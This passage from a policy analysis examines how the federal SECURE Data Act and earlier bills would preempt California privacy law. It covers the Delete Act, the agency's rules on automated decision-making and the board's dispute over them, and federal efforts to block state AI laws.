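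Later federal bills give the agency a stronger argument. Mahoney told the board in May 2024 that the APRA draft would only have let people tell brokers to stop collecting their data, so brokers could have kept selling what they already had. By June the sponsors had added deletion, and Soltani credited California's law with influencing them. The SECURE Data Act would create a national registry of brokers but no way to send all of them a deletion request. Congress had proposed such a mechanism in 2022, and Californians already had one in law by 2026, but the leading federal bill that year left it out.

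California has also added to the Delete Act, which now requires brokers to disclose whether they sell data to the federal government, developers of generative AI or foreign actors. Kemp said that more than 50 brokers reported selling to the federal government. According to the agency, the SECURE Data Act's registry would require brokers to disclose little more than the categories of data they collect and a link to their privacy policy. The disclosure requirement is a clearer case of a state improving on a federal proposal than the deletion system is. Eight other states considered laws like the Delete Act in 2026.

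### What "relates to" would displace

House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a broader test than displacing only laws "covered by" them.

In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a railroad safety case, the Supreme Court held that a federal rule "covers" a subject only if it substantially subsumes that subject, and that merely relating to it is not enough. The difference in wording could affect a New Jersey law that lets judges and police officers have their home addresses removed from the internet. If the federal act had no provision on the subject, New Jersey could argue under the older wording that the act did not cover its law. Under the new wording, a data broker could argue that the law is about removing personal data and therefore relates to the federal right to have data deleted.

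*H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a June 2 letter from state attorneys general to congressional leaders, lists the New Jersey law among those at risk. It also lists laws on data breach notification, medical confidentiality and the disposal of old records, as well as the right to sue for invasion of privacy under court-made law. The attorneys general cite *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), in which the Supreme Court called wording similar to the bill's "deliberately expansive". The Court held that states could not use their general laws against deceptive advertising to police airline fare advertisements, because federal law preempted state laws relating to fares.

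Courts have also set limits on the phrase. The attorneys general cite *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013) for its breadth, but in that case the Supreme Court unanimously let a man sue a towing company under New Hampshire law for disposing of his car. It held that a federal trucking law with "related to" in its preemption clause did not block his claims. Judges would therefore probably not strike down every law on the attorneys general's list. Companies could still challenge each one, and states would have to defend them for years without knowing which would survive. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, said in Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill* (2026) that on a broad reading the clause "could wipe out hundreds of laws in California alone".

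### The agency's case against the SECURE Data Act

Kemp set out the California Privacy Protection Agency's objections in *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), an April 27 letter to the House committee. One of the strongest objections is about opt-out signals, browser settings that tell every website a person visits not to sell her data. Twelve states require companies to honor them, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer them. The federal bill would have the Secretary of Commerce study the signals for three years. The attorneys general added that companies would not have to honor the signals even after the study unless Congress passed another law.

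The bill would also put weaker limits than California's law on what companies do with data they have collected. The CCPA limits how companies collect, use, keep and share data, and the agency's rules tie those limits to what a customer would reasonably expect. The SECURE Data Act would limit collection but not how long companies could keep data, and it would let them use data for any purpose "reasonably necessary or compatible" with one they had disclosed. The attorneys general pointed to the word "or", which would encourage companies to list every purpose they could think of in their privacy policies.

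The bill's list of sensitive data leaves out Social Security numbers, genetic data and the contents of messages, all of which California law includes. The bill would protect health information only when that information revealed a diagnosis, so a record of someone's symptoms might not qualify.

Two of Kemp's other objections need qualifying. He wrote that the bill would let companies charge for or ignore a person's privacy requests after the first two each year, whereas California sets no such cap on requests to delete data, correct it or stop its sale. That is accurate, but California does let companies refuse a person's requests to see her data after the first two each year. Kemp also warned that the bill does not ban "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they did not intend. The bill does require consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, and unambiguous", and European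 regulators have used nearly the same wording in European law against deceptive designs. California's express ban would be easier to enforce, but a company that tricked people into agreeing could still break the federal rule.

The SECURE Data Act would change enforcement more. Unlike the ADPPA, it would give the California agency no enforcement role, because only the FTC and state attorneys general could sue. They would first have to give a company 45 days to fix any violation, and according to the attorneys general's letter, states could not win civil penalties. A company could therefore wait for an official to complain, then fix the violation without paying a penalty.

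The SECURE Data Act offers Californians much less than the ADPPA, which offered stronger limits on data in return for the loss of California's ratchet. In 2019 Senator Booker asked, "Preemption in exchange for what?" That question is harder for the new bill's supporters to answer in California than it was for the ADPPA's supporters. Frank Pallone, who had been the ADPPA's lead sponsor, criticized the new bill, as did several privacy groups.

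At the board meeting on May 1, Mahoney said the bill would have a "catastrophic effect" on consumer privacy in California and many other states. Jennifer Urban, who chairs the board, called the bill very weak and said the agency could not support any law with broad preemption. Mactaggart attended by video the previous day, according to another transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), but he missed the roll call on May 1 and did not speak in the discussion of the bill.

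Speakers at the board's April 30 session had introduced a newer argument for state power. Urban said that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security regularly buy data from brokers that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump tried to remove in March 2025, told the board that state and private enforcement had become an "even more essential backstop". Her point and Mactaggart's similar warning to senators in 2019 are good reasons to have enforcers whom the president does not control. The SECURE Data Act would keep some of those enforcers, the state attorneys general, but they could enforce only Congress's rules.

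### The coalition and the bill's supporters

Bonta led the June 2 letter, and Kemp, 15 attorneys general and Hawaii's consumer protection office also signed it. Bonta said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Leads Coalition in Opposing Federal Legislation* (2026) that "federal action to protect Americans' privacy is essential" but should not come at the expense of strong state laws.

The letter's best evidence is a 2013 California law that extended the state's medical privacy law to software that stores people's health information. California could do this because HIPAA sets only minimum protections, and the state later used the law against the fertility app Glow. However, some states that also had something to lose did not sign the letter. Colorado, Montana, Nebraska and Texas are among the twelve states that require companies to honor opt-out signals, but they were not part of the coalition.

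Supporters argued for the bill at a House subcommittee hearing on June 3. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said companies should use data responsibly and keep it secure wherever a customer lives. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with different rules in different states. Brett Guthrie, the full committee's Republican chair, argued that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. Companies told Bloomberg Government that the bill would save them billions of dollars and help them challenge state enforcement.

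The complaint about many different laws is stronger than it was in 2019, when California had the only comprehensive one. Mahoney counted 21 or 22 by May 2026. But Watts's point about small businesses applies less to the CCPA, which does not cover most of them.

Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that backers called the bill a commonsense extension of existing state laws. This is a fair description when the bill is compared with the weaker ones. Mahoney herself said that the laws Alabama and Oklahoma passed in 2026 looked more like the federal bill than like California's. The bill would create new rights for people in the 28 or 29 states with no such law. A federal floor would also do this, but companies would still face differing state laws, and the bill's business supporters mainly want to end those differences.

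Kemp planned to lobby lawmakers in Washington in May, particularly California Republicans. He told Bloomberg Government that he might persuade some of them to "raise the ceiling a bit", though the agency would still object to any ceiling. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told the same outlet that the bill was a negotiating position and that Congress might change its wording to let the agency remain. Even then, the agency could end up enforcing federal rules weaker than California's current law.

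The latest known action on the bill as of December 2026 is the June 3 hearing, which Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) also covered. Unless the bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

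## Automated decision-making: state authority and the dispute over its reach

The CPRA required the California agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), a term the act did not define. The requirement expressly includes profiling, which means using software to analyze or predict things about a person, such as her health or performance at work. The rules had to let people opt out of a business's use of ADMT and request information about how it works. A business that receives such a request must meaningfully explain the logic behind its decisions and describe the likely outcome for the person asking.

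The CPRA did not settle whether people could opt out of automated decision-making when a human is also involved, and the agency's board argued about it for more than a year. For example, if a retail chain uses software to score job applications and reject everyone below 60 without anyone reading their applications, the software has made the decision. If a manager reads each application with the score beside it, it is harder to say who decided.

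### The opt-out and the ADPPA

The lack of an opt-out was one of the group's main objections to the ADPPA in 2022. Californians for Consumer Privacy wrote that artificial intelligence and facial recognition were increasingly making important decisions and were often wrong. It cited a test in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots.

EPIC agreed that California offered an opt-out and the federal bill did not, but said the ADPPA would leave California's in place. Californians for Consumer Privacy did not answer that claim in its line-by-line reply. It did correct EPIC's statement that the agency "can issue" rules on automated decisions, accurately noting that under the CPRA the agency "shall" adopt them, but this had no bearing on preemption.

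Section 404 of the ADPPA would have displaced only state laws "covered by" the act. Since the bill had no opt-out from automated decisions, EPIC could argue that nothing in it covered California's. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of such wording in *Easterwood* supports this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also reads the wording narrowly. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026) on the SECURE Data Act, it complained that under a "covered by" clause Congress would have to write every state's requirements into the federal law to preempt them all.

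A company could still have defined the subject more broadly. Section 207 of the ADPPA regulated algorithms, including those that only help a person decide, and other sections let people see their data and opt out of some uses of it. A court might have concluded that these sections together covered what companies owe people when they use algorithms. The right to learn the logic behind a decision was more vulnerable to preemption than the opt-out, because the bill had its own section on access. EPIC's reading of the opt-out was probably the better one, but both groups stated their readings as certain when a court would have had to decide. Congress could have settled the question by adding a line to section 404's list of surviving laws.

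EPIC also rated the ADPPA stronger on algorithms in other ways. The bill would have made the largest companies assess their algorithms every year for harms such as discriminatory effects and send the results to the FTC. Companies would also have had to evaluate an algorithm, including its training data, while designing it. Californians for Consumer Privacy replied that California's risk assessments covered all businesses. That overstates the CPRA, which requires assessments only where data processing presents a significant risk.

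The ADPPA would not have helped the job applicant, because it did not cover the data that employers collect from applicants. For customers, it would have barred a company from using software that denied a service to women, for example, but it would not have let a customer refuse to be scored. California's opt-out would let her refuse, but only if she knew about the software and took the trouble to object. EPIC was right that a ban on discrimination protects more people, but the opt-out was still worth keeping, as Californians for Consumer Privacy argued.

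The group also complained that the ADPPA's protections would start two years after it passed, while California's were about to begin. But if Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2022, the first federal algorithm assessments would have been due by the end of 2024, before California's assessment rules took effect in 2026.

### Mactaggart's dissent

By March 2024 the agency's staff had drafted a definition of ADMT that covered technology that uses personal information and computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Mactaggart, by then a board member, objected to the last part. He told the board on March 8 that it would make a loan decision count as automated even if a person had examined the application along with various computer outputs. "And that's crazy," he said, according to Consumer Watchdog. "I can't possibly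 support that." He argued that the definition would cover all software and went further than European law.

Vinhcent Le, a board member who had worked on the rules, worried that the same words were too weak. A company could claim its software had not "substantially" facilitated a decision. The retail chain, for instance, could say the manager had made the decision, even if she nearly always followed the score. Le argued that Californians should have stronger rights to know how companies make such decisions, especially people "trying to move up the ladder". Mactaggart replied that the board was "getting far afield from privacy".

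Urban, the board's chair, pointed out that the rules would apply only to significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, school enrollment and health care. This answers much of Mactaggart's complaint that the definition covered all software, because meeting the definition did not by itself create any duties, but it does not answer his loan example, which the draft would have covered. The board voted 3–2 to advance the draft. Lydia de la Torre, who voted with Mactaggart, warned that rules beyond the agency's authority could lead to lawsuits that took that authority away.

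On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking, with only Mactaggart opposed. The agency received 630 submissions by the following February, according to a transcript of the April 4 board meeting (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). About 430 came from a letter-writing campaign supporting the draft, 165 from industry and 13 from civil society organizations. Industry commonly wanted to limit the rules to decisions that software makes alone, while civil society organizations wanted to extend them to software that assists human decisions, without requiring that it do so "substantially".

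Mactaggart told the April meeting that he found the industry comments "very credible". He listed six legal challenges the agency could expect, including claims that its required notices and risk assessments were compelled speech under the First Amendment. He asked the board to pause the rules while staff reported on whether they would survive in court. He also cited the agency's own estimate that the rules would cost California businesses $3.5 billion. Jeffrey Worthe, who shared many of his doubts, thought the economic estimates varied too widely to mean much, recalling a range from a $30 billion loss for the state economy to a $280 billion gain.

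Mactaggart then said that adopting the rules would be "a complete gift to those seeking federal preemption" of the whole law and the agency. He was speaking as a board member, and his tone was very different from that of the group's 2022 analysis. The group had presented the opt-out as a protection against faulty AI, but Mactaggart now complained that the agency was trying to regulate AI "through the back door of privacy".

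He also explained why the statute was so open-ended. The CPRA's drafters had taken its language from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They left out "solely" because they thought it would create a huge loophole, and he now wished they had kept it. Later in the meeting he said that they had had something much narrower in mind, covering only entirely automated decisions. These two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if the drafters dropped the word to close a loophole, they must have meant to cover at least some decisions in which people take part. Liebert, another board member, reminded him that he had left the word out "for good reason".

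Mactaggart's argument is therefore stronger as policy than as a reading of the statute. The CPRA's text gave the board latitude to write rules on every influential score, though the board could reasonably decide that such rules would cost too much. The text gave it less latitude to omit rules on ADMT entirely. Worthe proposed removing ADMT from the package, and Mactaggart supported the idea, but Urban said that the statute required rules on the subject and that dropping them would itself create a legal risk.

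### What the agency cut and what remains

The final rules are closer to Mactaggart's position than to Le's. The agency dropped the words "substantially facilitate" and removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods from the list of significant decisions. It also dropped the ADMT requirements for behavioral advertising, which would have let customers opt out when a business profiled them to show its own ads. Mactaggart had argued that the CPRA's drafters specifically meant to allow such advertising. Governor Newsom, another opponent of federal preemption, had also urged the agency to narrow the draft. The board adopted the final rules unanimously in July 2025.

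The ADMT rules apply from January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The significant decisions still covered concern financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and health care.

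The rules still apply if the retail chain's manager approves each rejection without looking at the application, but not if she understands the score, reads the application and can overrule the software, even if she usually follows the score. Le was worried about this kind of case. Colorado's new law, which takes effect on the same day, is broader on this point because it covers software that materially influences a decision.

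A business covered by California's rules must give notice before it collects the data it plans to use. The notice must describe how the technology works and what the business will do for people who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

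Under one exception, an employer does not have to let job applicants opt out of software that only assesses their ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants would still have a right to notice and an explanation, but they might not be able to avoid the software.

### Automated decisions in the later federal bills

The first draft of the APRA, in April 2024, had a broader opt-out than California's final one. It would have applied when a company used an algorithm to make, or help a person make, a decision about matters such as housing, employment, health care or credit. With this opt-out, the APRA would almost certainly have preempted California's. But the sponsors removed the federal opt-out in June, along with the bill's algorithm assessments and civil rights section, so EPIC's 2022 argument that the federal law did not cover the subject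 would have applied again.

The SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of "reliance on profiling" for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, according to the bill's text on GovInfo. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Is America Finally Getting a National Data Privacy Law* (2026), the right covers only decisions made with no human review, involvement, oversight or intervention, including the denial of a job, a rental or a healthcare service.

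The SECURE Data Act's opt-out from profiling is similar to California's final rules but would be easier to avoid. Under the federal bill, the chain could probably avoid the opt-out by having an employee glance at every rejection. In California, the employee would have to understand the score and have the power to disregard it. California would be very unlikely to keep its version, because the bill preempts any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which include the profiling opt-out.

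The agency's April 2026 letter against the bill nevertheless does not mention the ADMT opt-out, though one of its many other objections is related. CalPrivacy pointed out that the bill would not require risk assessments, which businesses in California must carry out before they start risky processing and review at least every three years. The agency reads the bill as also barring states from requiring them.

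### Who decides, and how strictly

Mactaggart objected to the ADMT rules but did not support preemption. He wanted California to write the rules and to write them narrowly, a consistent position because who should write the rules is a separate question from how strict they should be. Le and Urban also wanted California to decide, but were willing to regulate more. Many businesses agree with Mactaggart that the agency's draft went too far, but want Congress to take the decision away from California.

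In June 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that Congress should preempt state privacy laws, citing an estimate that the agency's final rules would cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years. The estimate also covers rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and insurance, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the ADMT rules alone. The Chamber did not mention Mactaggart, though he had used a similar estimate to argue for cheaper state rules.

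The Chamber's statement supports part of his warning, since a leading business lobby did use the agency's rules to argue for preemption, though it did so after the agency had narrowed them. Industry had also been asking Congress for preemption since 2018, before the agency existed. Narrower rules may be easier to defend in Washington, but there is little sign that they make business groups more willing to let states regulate.

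### Federal proposals to block state AI laws

In May 2025, five weeks after Mactaggart's warning, House Republicans made a more sweeping federal proposal. They added a provision to a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. It covered software that influences human decisions as well as software that replaces them, so it would have blocked California's ADMT rules before they were final. The provision targeted every state's AI laws, and nothing suggests that California's draft prompted it.

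Kemp wrote to the House committee on May 12 to oppose the halt. In the letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) argued that the halt would overrule the voters who had ordered the agency to write the rules, and that it had nothing to do with the budget. In its announcement of the letter, *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill*, the agency added that automated tools at work could reveal an employee's pregnancy or sexual orientation. The agency's strongest point was that the halt would remove state protections without supplying federal ones. Even the privacy bills that the agency opposed would have given people some rights in exchange. The House passed the provision, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it, after senators had discussed shortening it to five years.

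House leaders tried again in November by proposing to add a similar halt to the annual defense bill. A draft executive order that circulated the same week would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The agency opposed both in *CalPrivacy Opposes New Federal Efforts to Block State Protections*, where Kemp said, "We cannot afford to press pause on privacy." Congress passed the defense bill in December without the halt.

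President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, created the task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order can pressure states, but a president cannot void a state law by executive order, as EPIC's Alan Butler pointed out that month. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's original AI act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its original act in May, before any court ruled on the lawsuits against it.

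In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a narrower proposal in June 2026. The draft would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and is aimed at laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). They also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI.

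On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. Californians for Consumer Privacy has asked Congress for the same arrangement on privacy since 2018. The proposal's chances in the House improve when Democrats take control in January 2027, though someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that generally preempts state regulation of AI.

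California's ADMT rules would probably survive the FRONTIER Act even without a floor, because they apply to businesses that use the technology. A company that built its own hiring software might argue that it was a developer, but the rules concern how it treats applicants, not the audits or incident reports that the bill covers. The SECURE Data Act threatens the rules more directly, although it is a privacy bill, not an AI bill.
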